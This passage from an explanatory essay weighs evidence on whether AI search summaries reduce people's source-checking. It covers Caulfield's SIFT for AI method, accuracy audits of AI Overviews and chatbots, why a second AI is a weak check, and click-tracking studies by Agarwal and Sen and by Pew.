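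*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, a related series of experiments, likewise found that encouraging people to search raised belief in both false and true news. Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better*, offer a different reading of study 5. They analysed 765 queries about false articles from people who then reached a clear verdict. Those who correctly rejected the article had made more queries, averaging 1.82 against 1.53. Their queries also shared fewer words with the headline and returned sites rated more reliable. Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that how people search matters more than whether they search.

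Their analysis can't fully establish this because it includes only people who searched. Their own experiment has the same limitation. In it, 200 people searched to evaluate new false articles, and about 59 percent identified the article as false while 31 percent believed it. Still, the reanalysis explains how both sides can be partly right about skill. Many people check in ways that don't help them, while others search well enough to reach the right answer and so have a skill to lose.

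### What a low average leaves out

A small number of good checkers can protect many people who never check anything. The students who missed the lobbyist behind minimumwage.com could have found, with one search, an article by someone who had already made the connection. Checker A also built on other people's checking. Elsweiler and colleagues cite studies in which published fact-checks helped readers identify accurate information. This kind of protection depends on the few best checkers, so an average score is a poor measure of it.

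The few students who had the skill might be worth worrying about. They made up four percent of the national study, or about 138 people, and scores varied with students' grades, family background and where they lived. If summaries led such people to stop checking sources, the average score would hardly change, but their friends and readers might no longer be warned about unreliable claims. The Stanford tests cannot show whether this is happening, because they did not follow strong students over time. Professional fact checkers are probably the least likely to lose the skill, since they practice it daily at work, unlike someone who only checks claims for her family.

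Even if most people had little skill to lose, summaries might still keep young people from developing it. How serious this is depends on what they would have learned otherwise, and the evidence suggests that browsing alone taught most teenagers little. Before any lessons, only 8 of 109 responses in *Measuring what matters* showed an attempt to investigate a climate website by leaving it. After five hour-long lessons, 61 percent did. Breakstone and colleagues found that scores differed by school grade, so some students may improve with age, but a single round of tests cannot separate the effect of searching from that of schooling. If students learn the skill mainly from teaching, summaries will do more harm by letting them skip the exercises than by replacing their casual searches.

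Finally, even unskilled searchers sometimes catch errors. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched false videos about the pandemic, then searched for information about them. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9, though some of the fall may be because they had longer to think. In *Althea* (2026), people who searched for themselves judged claims more accurately than a control group. However, *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) found no evidence that people who checked more extensively were more likely to reach the right answer, particularly on difficult questions.

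The Stanford tasks and the false articles involved material that hid its origins or that unreliable sites had repeated. Some mistakes in AI summaries are easier to catch. For example, if a summary contradicts a page it cites, a reader can find the mistake by opening that page and reading the relevant sentence, without knowing how to investigate a lobbying group. Someone who would fail the task on co2science.org may well manage this, so she still has a useful habit to lose if summaries lead her to stop opening pages.

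## The view that AI can do the comparing

A language model can also read one sentence on a cited page, and it can get through dozens of pages while a person opens one. On the third view, it matters little if people lose practice at comparing sources, because AI can do it for them. They would then need to be good at asking the model for evidence on both sides, better sources and anything it left out.

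This view is more persuasive because most people searched badly before AI. Most students never left minimumwage.com, and some people who looked up false stories pasted in the headline and found more copies of the same story. A model with web search checks other sites by default and writes its own queries. In *Google Just Changed Research Forever*, fitzyhistory, who has taught research skills for 30 years, writes that Google's AI Mode can finish in seconds a research task that once took hours or days.

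Zhang and Pradeep's *READPROBE* (2023) describes an early tool that uses a model to do lateral reading for the user. Users pasted in a text they were unsure about, and an OpenAI model wrote five questions that the text left unanswered. The tool searched Bing for each question, and the model answered from the top three results with a citation for every sentence. Users in a small pilot liked the tool, but Zhang and Pradeep acknowledged that only a large study with a control group could show whether it helped people judge information. They also found that the model sometimes left out a relevant page, although they had instructed it to cite every one.

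### Questioning the model instead of the pages

The educator Mike Caulfield has worked out one of the fullest versions of this view. He devised SIFT, a widely taught routine for checking claims online: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. In an interview with Panke, *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets*, he said he thought ChatGPT was "junk" for verification when he first tried it in November 2022. He changed his mind when chatbots gained web search. He calls using the two together "scaffolded search", because the AI helps a person through a complicated search and summarizes what it finds.

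One of Caulfield's two reasons for starting with the AI is that people often can't see where a claim comes from. In *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, he compares the person who shares a claim on social media to a mail carrier, whom nobody would question about the contents of a flyer. In 2023, his team counted views of Twitter posts about the October 7 attacks over three days. Posts from the six most popular news sources had 112 million views, while posts from seven accounts with no traditional website, almost all of which shared unsourced information, had 1.6 billion. Investigating such accounts tells readers little, so he advises them to go straight to the claim.

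Caulfield's other reason concerns the choice of pages. In *Look before you leap*, he describes someone who searches for vitamin K and eczema, lands on a site that sells skin cream, and mistakes its content for medical advice. With AI search, she can ask for a table of statements from medical associations, and ask whether a listed journal is respected, before she opens anything. This is click restraint with better information than a list of links provides. But the answer about the journal comes from the same system that suggested the journal, so she still has only one source on its quality.

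Caulfield's draft of "SIFT for AI" has four steps: get the claim into the model, ask about the evidence, ask for better sources, and open the links to check whether the model presented them accurately. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield tried the second step on a post blaming the company Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. He pasted the post into AI Mode, skipped the answer, which largely restated the post, and asked for the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play. The second answer added the company's side, including a claim that one busy Saturday of casual bowling can bring in about $60,000, more than a league does in 36 weeks. Caulfield noticed that many of the citations led to Reddit, and he would want to trace the figure before relying on it.

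In more than a thousand tests of AI Mode, he found that almost any neutral follow-up question improved the average answer. He scored the answers with an automatic grader he built and reports no error rates, so it is hard to tell how often the improved answers were right. He has not tested the four steps in a classroom and says he wishes he had the resources. The steps build partly on work that Google paid for in 2025, which he discloses while denying that it influenced him.

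Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* uses a lesson to answer the possible objection that students who ask a model for the evidence are handing over the thinking as well. The lesson concerned a study that supposedly showed chocolate improves memory. Participants followed links from the AI's answer to the original paper and saw that its highlights mentioned flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate. They then had the AI put the evidence and rebuttals in a table, and argued about which items were convincing. Caulfield argues that beginners could not have come up with the list of objections, but could evaluate it once the AI had given them a "preliminary map". This answer is plausible for a class whose teacher sends students to the paper, but someone reading a summary alone has to think of checking the paper herself.

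Caulfield wants readers to do some of the comparing themselves. In his last step, he tells them to "get out of the LLM to check the LLM", and Teaching in Higher Ed quotes him as saying that AI "doesn't naturally think in terms of provenance", meaning where information came from. In *Mike Caulfield /projects/*, he describes his own fact-checking prompt, Deep Background, as a research assistant that leaves the conclusions to the researcher. He also distinguishes between products. A description of one of his videos, listed with *Critical Thinking with AI Mode #44*, calls AI Overviews a product that "should be taken off the market" and rates AI Mode more highly. An opinion piece in Education Week (2025) similarly argues that AI can be good at supplying context, but only for people who recognize how fallible it is and learn how to prompt it.

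A bolder version of the view is that readers can simply accept the AI's comparison. Whether that is right depends on how accurate the AI's answers are.

### Tests of AI as a checker

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with 80 crowdworkers. Each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half were true. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten paragraphs that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia, or a verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, had written from those paragraphs.

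| What participants saw | Accuracy on all claims | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and ten paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and GPT-3.5's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People who read GPT-3.5's explanations took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for people who read the paragraphs, and were about as accurate. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, its readers did worse than chance. Overall, they were no more accurate than GPT-3.5 alone, which was right about 78 percent of the claims. Si and colleagues showed other participants either the paragraphs and the explanation together or arguments for both verdicts. Both approaches reduced overreliance (accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong), but neither made people more accurate than the paragraphs alone did.

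GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the trade-off changes with a better model. If the model had been right 95 percent of the time and people had trusted it to the same degree, a rough calculation from the table suggests they would have judged about 84 percent of the claims correctly, compared with 73 percent for people who read the paragraphs. The trust that hurt people when GPT-3.5 was wrong would have helped them on average, though not on the 5 percent of claims the better model got wrong. The experiment is also only partly about source comparison, because everything participants read came from Wikipedia.

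In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on real questions that people had asked chatbots. An automatic fact checker split the answers to factual questions into claims and searched Google for evidence on each. Letting the models search the web, as Caulfield would recommend, helped less than the researchers expected. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's factuality score rose from 0.867 to 0.916 out of 1, but GPT-5.4's barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.896, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell slightly, from 0.878 to 0.852.

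These scores cover only questions that a single good source could settle. Ceron and colleagues classified 60 percent of information-seeking questions as analytical, meaning they call for interpretation, comparison or advice. Comparing sources matters most for those questions, and a score for factual accuracy is weak evidence of whether a model weighed the sources well. The study also tested models without users, so it can't show whether people would have reached better conclusions with the models' help.

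### How often the answers are wrong

Journalists and researchers have also tested the products that people use. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the November midterm elections. Aral and colleagues cite an older test in which Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT Search to identify where quotations came from. The results are not directly comparable because the tests counted different things.

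| Systems | When tested | What the test counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search, cited by Aral and colleagues | 2024 | Confidently wrong answers about the source of a quotation | 73% |
| Google AI Overviews, by Xu and colleagues | March and April 2026 | Claims without proper support in the cited pages | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, by Ceron and colleagues | 2026 | How well factual answers did in an automatic fact check | 0.85 to 0.92 out of 1 |
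| Seven chatbots, reported by McQue | October 2026 | Wrong or outdated answers on voting logistics | 14% |

Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support about one claim in nine, but an unsupported claim can still be true. Only 48 percent of the claims in the climate category had support, mostly because of questions about the weather. Google had taken the temperatures from live data, and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers collected them. The researchers also left out social media pages. If those pages supported every unsupported claim in the summaries that cited them, the overall rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3 percent.

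A summary may also faithfully repeat a false claim from its source, which Xu and colleagues would have counted as supported. Their audit therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many claims are false.

The claims most likely to be false are the 2.7 percent that contradicted a cited page. One summary described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while a source said the spacecraft would loop around it without going into orbit. Aral and colleagues describe a more serious mistake of this kind, in which an AI Overview claimed that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study it referred to had found the higher risk in women who decided against an abortion.

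The risk to a reader also depends on the question. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 42 percent of the summaries had support for every claim, while nearly 3 percent had no support for most of their claims. Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 95 percent, followed by politics at 94 percent. The researchers suggest that Google may apply stricter rules where errors do more harm.

In the test of election questions that McQue reported, about one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit behind the test, said that it got comparable results on the web. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.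 These questions are probably harder than most because voting rules differ between states and can change shortly before an election, but one visit to an official election website can settle many of them.

### Which sources the AI compares

An AI that compares sources for a reader also selects them. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google on December 7 and 8, 2025. For each query, they compared the pages cited in the AI Overview, the pages in the ordinary results and the pages cited by the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. It averaged 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results. Each had about nine pages, so the two lists shared roughly three.

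A reader who skips the ordinary search results therefore misses pages that are mostly not the ones the AI summary cites. Three audits reached different conclusions about whether the missed pages are better or worse.

| Audit of AI Overviews | Queries | Sources compared with ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 | Fixed sets of real searches, repeated a year later | Less credible, and more often from the most visited sites |
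| Grossman and colleagues, December 2025 | Benchmark queries, with separate sets on trending and sensitive topics | Less often from popular, government or educational sites, and less credible on sensitive topics |
| Xu and colleagues, March and April 2026 | Trending searches, about half of them on sports | More credible, and less concentrated on a few websites |

Different queries probably explain some of the disagreement between the audits. In Xu and colleagues' sample of trending searches, social media made up 41 percent of the ordinary first-page links but only 14 percent of the links in the summaries. A summary can easily improve on results with that much social media. It is harder to improve on the results for a political question, where ordinary search is more likely to return official sites and established publishers. Google may also have changed the system between the audits.

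Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely to cite websites that block Google's AI crawler, even though the system could still read them. Sources can therefore be left out for a reason that has little to do with their quality. According to NJIT, the university where most of the team works, Nature and the New York Times are among the publishers that opted out and barely appear in the summaries. A person comparing sources on a scientific or political claim would want to see what such publishers reported.

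The summaries also present fewer points of view. Aral and colleagues found less variety in the text of AI results than in traditional results, in every category of information. Grossman and colleagues found that, on sensitive topics, 33.4 percent of AI Overviews took a stance, compared with 5.6 percent of Gemini's answers. Asking for the evidence on both sides, as Caulfield does, is a sensible response, but a reader first has to suspect that there is another side.

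It is also unclear whether a model can tell which sources deserve trust. Schlichtkrull (2024) pointed out that developers did not usually expect models with web search to distrust the pages they retrieved. He proposed a new task in which models find and summarize signs of a publisher's reliability and leanings, and he assembled 6,709 examples of such background checks. The fact checkers did something similar when they looked up the Employment Policies Institute. None of the three audits tested whether AI Overviews do these checks. Eight links in a summary may also all lead back to one press release, and the audits did not test whether the cited pages were independent of each other.

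### Whether the citations permit a check

Readers can correct some of these mistakes if the citations let them check, but some kinds are much easier to catch than others.

The easiest errors to catch are claims that a cited page contradicts, such as the one about Artemis II, because the reader only has to open the right page. Claims that no cited page mentions are more than twice as common and take more work to check. To be sure the support is missing, a reader would have to search every cited page, and a typical AI Overview cites eight. If the summary repeats a mistake from its source, a reader who opens that source will find the claim there and take it as confirmed. To catch the mistake, she needs a second source, which the summary may not have cited.

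Links to well-known sources are not much of a guide to a summary's accuracy either. Xu and colleagues found almost no relation between the credibility of a summary's sources and the share of its claims that had support, with a correlation of about 0.05. An AI can do well at choosing good pages but badly at reporting them accurately, or the reverse.

Spot checks can also mislead. Caulfield told Panke that when he tested his Deep Background prompt on Gemini 2.5, the first links in each answer worked, and the invented ones began around the tenth or eleventh. He found them only because he went through the links one by one. If he had clicked just the first few, he would have recommended Gemini to teachers.

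### Why a second AI is a weaker check than a second source

A reader who doubts one AI's answer can ask another. This would be an excellent check if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 10 percent of questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second is right in nine out of ten cases where the first is wrong, and both are wrong on only 1 percent of questions. If the second instead fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 5 percent. When both give the same wrong answer, the reader will probably trust it more than she did before she asked the second system.

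One reason AI systems may make the same mistakes is that they read the same pages. In the closest evidence, Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini had even less overlap in sources with each other than either had with ordinary search. Their average similarity was 0.11, or about two shared pages out of nine. This is somewhat reassuring, but different pages can carry the same story. When reliable outlets have not yet covered a false story, as in Aslett and colleagues' experiments, two AIs could read entirely different pages and still repeat the same falsehood. Grossman and colleagues did not compare the systems' errors, so their study does not measure how often this happens.

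AI systems can also share errors because of their training. AI Overviews run on a version of Gemini, so a reader who checks one against the other is comparing closely related systems. Models from competing companies are also trained on much of the same text, so the same popular myth can be in all of them before they retrieve any pages. A reader who gives two systems the same slanted question can also bias both answers in the same direction.

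Asking the same AI twice is weaker still, though it catches some errors. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, describes Caulfield's example of a photo said to show Shirley Slade. AI Mode usually recognized that the claim about the photo was false but occasionally accepted it, so a second try could expose the mistake. Caulfield instead followed up by asking for the evidence for and against the photo being real, and the answer concluded that it was fake. In a passage quoted on the blog kau.sh, he explains that a "wrong" response is often only a first pass, and that a second pass nearly always improves it if the user doesn't push for a particular result. Asking again won't help with an error that the model makes every time.

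A second AI is more useful when it can read the sources. Xu and colleagues used Grok 4.1, a model from a different company, to check Google's summaries. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98. This is good evidence for the delegation view, because it shows that a model can check citations reliably and on a scale that no group of readers could match. However, Grok's task was narrower than comparing sources. It judged whether the cited pages supported a claim, but did not look for other pages that might show the claim to be false.

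Ceron and colleagues had their checker look for evidence on the open web, which comes closer to source comparison. But the checker relied on a smaller version of GPT-5.4, one of the models they were testing. If both models misread a page in the same way, the checker would have marked the mistake as correct.

### How much error remains

Delegation can leave people with fewer false beliefs even if they check less, provided that the answers are accurate enough. Suppose that a summary is wrong at rate e, that readers check it with probability p, and that a check catches a share c of the errors. The error that remains is

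e(1 − pc)

The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not come from any of the audits.

| Situation | Error rate of summaries (e) | Chance of a check (p) | Share of errors a check catches (c) | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers check fairly often | 10% | 30% | 80% | 7.6% |
| Readers check less | 10% | 10% | 80% | 9.2% |
| Readers check less and do it badly | 10% | 10% | 40% | 9.6% |
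| Summaries improve and nobody checks | 2% | 0% | not relevant | 2.0% |

When the chance of a check falls from 30 to 10 percent, the remaining error rises by 1.6 percentage points. A fairly small improvement in the summaries would offset this. If their error rate fell from 10 to about 8.3 percent, the remaining error for readers who check 10 percent of the time would return to 7.6 percent. If it fell to 2 percent, even people who never check would have less remaining error than the diligent readers in the first row. The third row shows that a loss of skill makes little difference to the average when people rarely check.

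The formula assumes that readers are equally likely to check right and wrong answers. A reader who is good at questioning the model would do better than the formula predicts. Suppose she checks only one answer in ten, but those include half of all the wrong answers. Then p is 50 percent for the wrong answers, and the remaining error is 6 percent, lower than if she checked 30 percent of answers at random. This is the best case for Caulfield's approach, but it depends on her sensing which answers are doubtful, and a fluent summary gives her few clues.

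An average error rate also counts all mistakes equally, whether they concern a film's release year or the deadline for registering to vote. It also doesn't show whether people make the same mistakes or different ones. When people read different pages, their mistakes differ, and someone who read a better page can correct a friend. If everyone in a county gets the same wrong deadline from one summary, nobody has a reason to question it. This could happen even if summaries were wrong only 2 percent of the time.

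Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews varied more than ordinary search results when they ran the same query twice, so two people who ask the same question may see different summaries. That gives them a chance to notice a disagreement, but it also makes a mistake harder to report, because whoever checks the report may get a correct answer.

Finally, to bring the error rate down to 2 percent, developers have to find and correct the mistakes, and they need people who can judge whether an automatic checker is right. Xu and colleagues trusted Grok's verdicts only after two people had checked a sample of them against the sources by hand.

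## Do people still open and compare sources?

People's checking habits partly determine how much error a summary leaves in their beliefs. Checking usually means opening another page, which browsing software can record. The best evidence comes from Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, because they randomly assigned people to see Google's AI Overviews or not.

### An experiment that hid the summaries

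Agarwal and Sen recruited participants in the United States in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. They installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks. The researchers also used the extension to check participants' previous 20 days of browsing and exclude people who hardly used the web. They followed the remaining 1,065 people for two weeks each.

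The extension changed nothing for 396 participants. For another 374, it removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to Google's conversational AI Mode whenever they searched. More than 95 percent of people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so few could have acted differently because they guessed the study's purpose.

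These two groups made 70,132 searches, and Google produced a summary for about 42 percent of them. The table gives the results from the April 2026 draft. An outside click is a click on an unsponsored link that leads away from Google, and a zero-click search has no outside clicks.

| Searches | Group | Outside clicks per search | Zero-click searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary | Summaries shown | 0.38 | 72% |
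| Google produced a summary | Summaries hidden | 0.61 | 54% |
| Google produced no summary | Summaries shown | 0.63 | 50% |
| Google produced no summary | Summaries hidden | 0.66 | 47% |

A summary therefore reduced outside clicks by about 38 percent. When Google produced no summary for the extension to hide, the small differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so it is unlikely that the second group simply contained people who click more often.

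Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing, the new version covers 68,089 searches and reports 0.37 outside clicks per search with summaries and 0.62 without. The estimated fall in clicks is now 39.8 percent. The zero-click rate was 73 percent with summaries and 54 percent without. The revision also separates searches by purpose. Hiding the summary added 0.26 clicks per search when people wanted information, which was the purpose of 71 percent of searches. It had no clear effect when they wanted to reach a particular website or buy something, though there were fewer of these searches and the estimates are less certain. Comparing sources matters mainly when people are searching for information.

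The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80 percent of them. On those searches, people averaged 0.32 outside clicks with the summary and 0.60 without it. When the summary was further down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. Google chose the positions, so the two kinds of search may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern fits Aral and colleagues' expectation that people favour whatever comes first. Without a summary at the top, clicks on the first ordinary result rose from 0.12 to 0.23 per search, the largest gain of any result. Many of the extra visits may therefore reflect trust in Google's ranking more than a careful choice among sources.

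Hiding the summaries did not make people less satisfied. Both groups rated their overall satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. In an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal cautioned that participants gave these ratings only after two weeks, when they might have forgotten small gains in convenience. But people without summaries made about 60 percent more clicks to outside sites on the affected searches and did not report more difficulty finding information. The extra effort seems to have been too small for them to remember as a nuisance.

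Summaries contain their own links, but people rarely clicked them. In an article on the policy implications, Agarwal and Sen write that about 8 percent of clicks came from citations in AI Overviews. If that means 8 percent of clicks on pages with a summary, people opened about three citations per hundred summaries. Individual websites may depend more on these links. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of those features to see how many visitors it would lose.

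People in the AI Mode group clicked even less, making 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches in the group that saw Google as usual. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory, mainly because many people dropped out, either by uninstalling the extension or by installing another that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who stayed probably minded AI Mode less than those who left, so the groups were no longer comparable. Even those who stayed rated their satisfaction with AI Mode at only about 2.9 out of 5.

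Clicks per search may also look higher than they were, because Agarwal and Sen counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, even though a person can ask several questions in it. They anticipated this problem in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the plan they registered the day before the experiment began. The drop in clicking among those who stayed could therefore be larger than measured.

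### How much comparing the clicks allow for

The experiment studied traffic to publishers, and much of the interest in it comes from competition policy. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) presents it as the evidence regulators in Europe and Brazil need for their cases on Google's AI search. The April draft does not give the share of searches in which people opened two or more pages, but its averages set an upper limit on that share. The calculation below uses those averages and is not one of Agarwal and Sen's own results.

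| Per 100 searches for which Google produced a summary | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outside clicks | 38 | 61 |
| Searches with at least one outside click | 28 | 46 |
| Clicks after the first | 10 | 15 |

The last row is the first minus the second. Every search with two or more clicks includes at least one click after the first, so there cannot be more such searches than there are later clicks:

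share with two or more clicks ≤ average clicks per search − share with at least one click

In April, people opened two or more outside pages in at most 15 percent of these searches without summaries (0.61 − 0.46) and at most 10 percent with them (0.38 − 0.28). In June, the limits were 16 and 10 percent. The true shares are lower if some people opened three or more pages. For example, if everyone who opened more than one page opened exactly three, the April shares would be 7.5 and 5 percent.

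Either true share could be well below its limit, so the gap between the two limits is not an estimate of how much comparing fell. On average, summaries removed 23 clicks per 100 searches, of which 18 were first clicks and 5 were later ones. Most of the loss therefore came from searches in which people would have opened a page but now opened none.

When people clicked, they opened about as many pages with summaries (1.36 on average) as without (1.33). This doesn't prove that each person kept comparing sources as usual, because the searches that still lead to a click may be the harder ones. But it fits the view that most people had little habit of comparing sources to lose. Even without summaries, at least 85 percent of these searches led to one outside page or none. Clicks after the first, the only ones that could open a second page from the same search, fell by a third with summaries, which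 gives some support to the view that people are losing practice.

People who click two results aren't always comparing sources. They may open the second page only because the first was broken, or the two pages may not be independent. The share of searches in which people compare sources is therefore even smaller than the share with two clicks.

On the other hand, people can compare sources across several searches. Checker A needed a new search to find the SourceWatch entry and a footnote to reach the radio story. In Agarwal and Sen's data, the new search would count as having one outside click, and the click on the footnote would not count as a click from Google. The limit therefore excludes some of the best checking. To include it, researchers would have to group searches on the same claim and follow people from page to page.

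A person who reads a summary and then opens one page has also consulted two texts. If the summary cites that page, she can check whether the summary reports it accurately, but she still has only one independent source. People made even this check through a link on the results page in at most 28 percent of the searches with a visible summary.

### Pew's browsing records

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on 900 American adults who let an app track their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18 percent of them produced an AI summary.

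| What people did next | Pages with a summary | Pages without a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Some of the difference comes from what people were searching for. Summaries appeared for 60 percent of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8 percent of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website and will click through whether or not Google shows a summary, while someone who asks when the clocks change may need only the date.

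Pew also had to reconstruct the results pages people had seen, because it had a record only of the addresses they visited. It ran the same searches again between April 7 and 17, and Google may have changed some of the results by then. Pew counted a click only if the next address a person visited matched a link on the reconstructed page, and it collected at most three of the links cited in each summary, so it could miss a click on a fourth. This may partly explain why Pew recorded far less clicking than Agarwal and Sen, whose extension registered each click as it happened. Because Pew looked only at the next page visited, it also couldn't tell whether anyone went back for a second source.

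The experiment used random assignment, and the lack of it is the main weakness of Pew's data. The experiment found that outside clicks fell by nearly 40 percent, and Pew's figures imply that clicks on ordinary results fell by nearly half. The two numbers measure slightly different things, but they make it hard to attribute the whole difference to the kinds of questions that bring up summaries.

The effect on any one site can be much smaller. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports an estimate by University of Washington researchers that AI Overviews cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 percent. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, outside clicks were about 19 percent lower in the group that saw summaries, across all searches, including those without a summary. Wikipedia may have lost less because it is one of the sites that summaries cite most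 often.

### Google's replies

Google rejected Pew's findings. A spokesperson told Search Engine Journal that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that did not represent search traffic. Pew stood by its work, and its Aaron Smith said in a BBC News report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*, that the findings broadly agreed with those of web analytics firms. Whether the searches Pew studied were representative is hard for outsiders to settle, since only Google can see all of its traffic. Agarwal and Sen's participants were not a sample of all Google users either.

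Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave a fuller reply two weeks after Pew published, in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025). She wrote that total unpaid clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She accepted that people may not click after a quick question, such as when the next full moon is, but said people were searching more and asking longer questions.

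This is consistent with a fall in clicks per search, because total clicks can hold steady if people search more. Reid did not publish the figures behind her statement, so outsiders can't check it. Agarwal and Sen found no sign that summaries led people to search more, but their estimate is imprecise. People who saw summaries made about 98 searches in two weeks, about five more than those who did not, with a margin of error of roughly 17 either way. Two weeks is also too short to show whether summaries gradually lead people to bring new kinds of questions to Google.

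Stable click totals would not show that people compare sources as much as before. If someone asks twice as many questions and opens a page for half as large a share of them, her total clicks stay the same, but she accepts many more answers without opening a page.

Reid also claimed that the clicks had become better. She defined a quality click as one after which the user doesn't quickly click back, and wrote that Google was sending websites slightly more of these than a year earlier. She has since argued that AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, in which people open a page, take a quick fact and leave, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*.

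In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen tested whether summaries mainly removed short and useless visits. If so, the group without summaries should have made more of these visits, but it did not. PPC Land reports that the two groups were alike in how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left a page within ten seconds without doing anything on it, and how long they stayed. Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something else, such as purchases, which the extension couldn't see. Clicks on the citations inside summaries were too few to test separately.

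In December 2026, Google began showing website owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. It said that half of the sites that appear in those features daily have a higher click rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data*, found that most of the sites he checked did not. He also points out that the new reports can't show how many clicks AI has displaced.

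A long visit to a site doesn't reliably show that someone is comparing sources well. Under Reid's definition, a fact checker who glances at an unfamiliar site, then returns to the results to look up its owner, has made a low-quality click, while the students who stayed on minimumwage.com and read it closely would have made high-quality ones.

### What people say about their own checking

Checking appears much more common in surveys than in browsing records. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a May 2025 survey of 1,503 adults by researchers from Google and the Ad Council, a nonprofit that makes public service advertisements. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, race, region and income. Seventy percent of respondents thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

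In response to one question, people described in their own words whether they check what AI gives them, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75 percent said they check at least sometimes, including 13 percent who said they always do. The 24 percent who said they check rarely or not at all included some who used AI only for fun or for unimportant tasks, and others who thought checking would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

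Only 25 percent mentioned comparing the AI's answer with other sources. Other checks included rereading the answer, correcting its grammar and tone, and seeing whether it had followed the instructions. The question also covered every use of generative AI, from work emails to images, not just search summaries. The survey is therefore better evidence that people know they should check than that they compare sources.

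The survey and the browsing records can both be right, because the survey counted people and the records counted searches. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw summaries made an average of 16 outside clicks over two weeks on the roughly 40 searches that produced a summary. Someone with that record can truthfully say she sometimes checks sources, even though most of her searches end without a click. She may also save her checking for important questions. Several respondents said they check sources when working for a client or an employer, but not for a casual query.

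People also check some summaries without clicking anything on the page that showed them. A person who doubts a chatbot's answer may type the question into Google, as several respondents said they do. If an AI Overview agrees with the chatbot, she may stop there and feel that she has checked. She may then report that she compared two sources, although she only consulted a second AI and the log shows a zero-click search.

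Finally, people tend to describe their habits as better than they are, especially when asked about something they believe they should do. Kelley and colleagues had no browsing records to compare with the answers, so the size of this error is unknown. Surveying people and also recording their browsing with an extension would show how many of those who say "always" actually do.

The survey also hints at how the habit of checking changes. One respondent checked at first but grew more trusting after using AI for a long time, as Trattner's model predicts for someone who sees mostly correct answers. Others checked because they had caught the AI inventing references. About 11 percent said they check when something looks suspicious, which works only if they can sense the mistake, and how often people do is a separate question.

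### What clicks cannot show about skill

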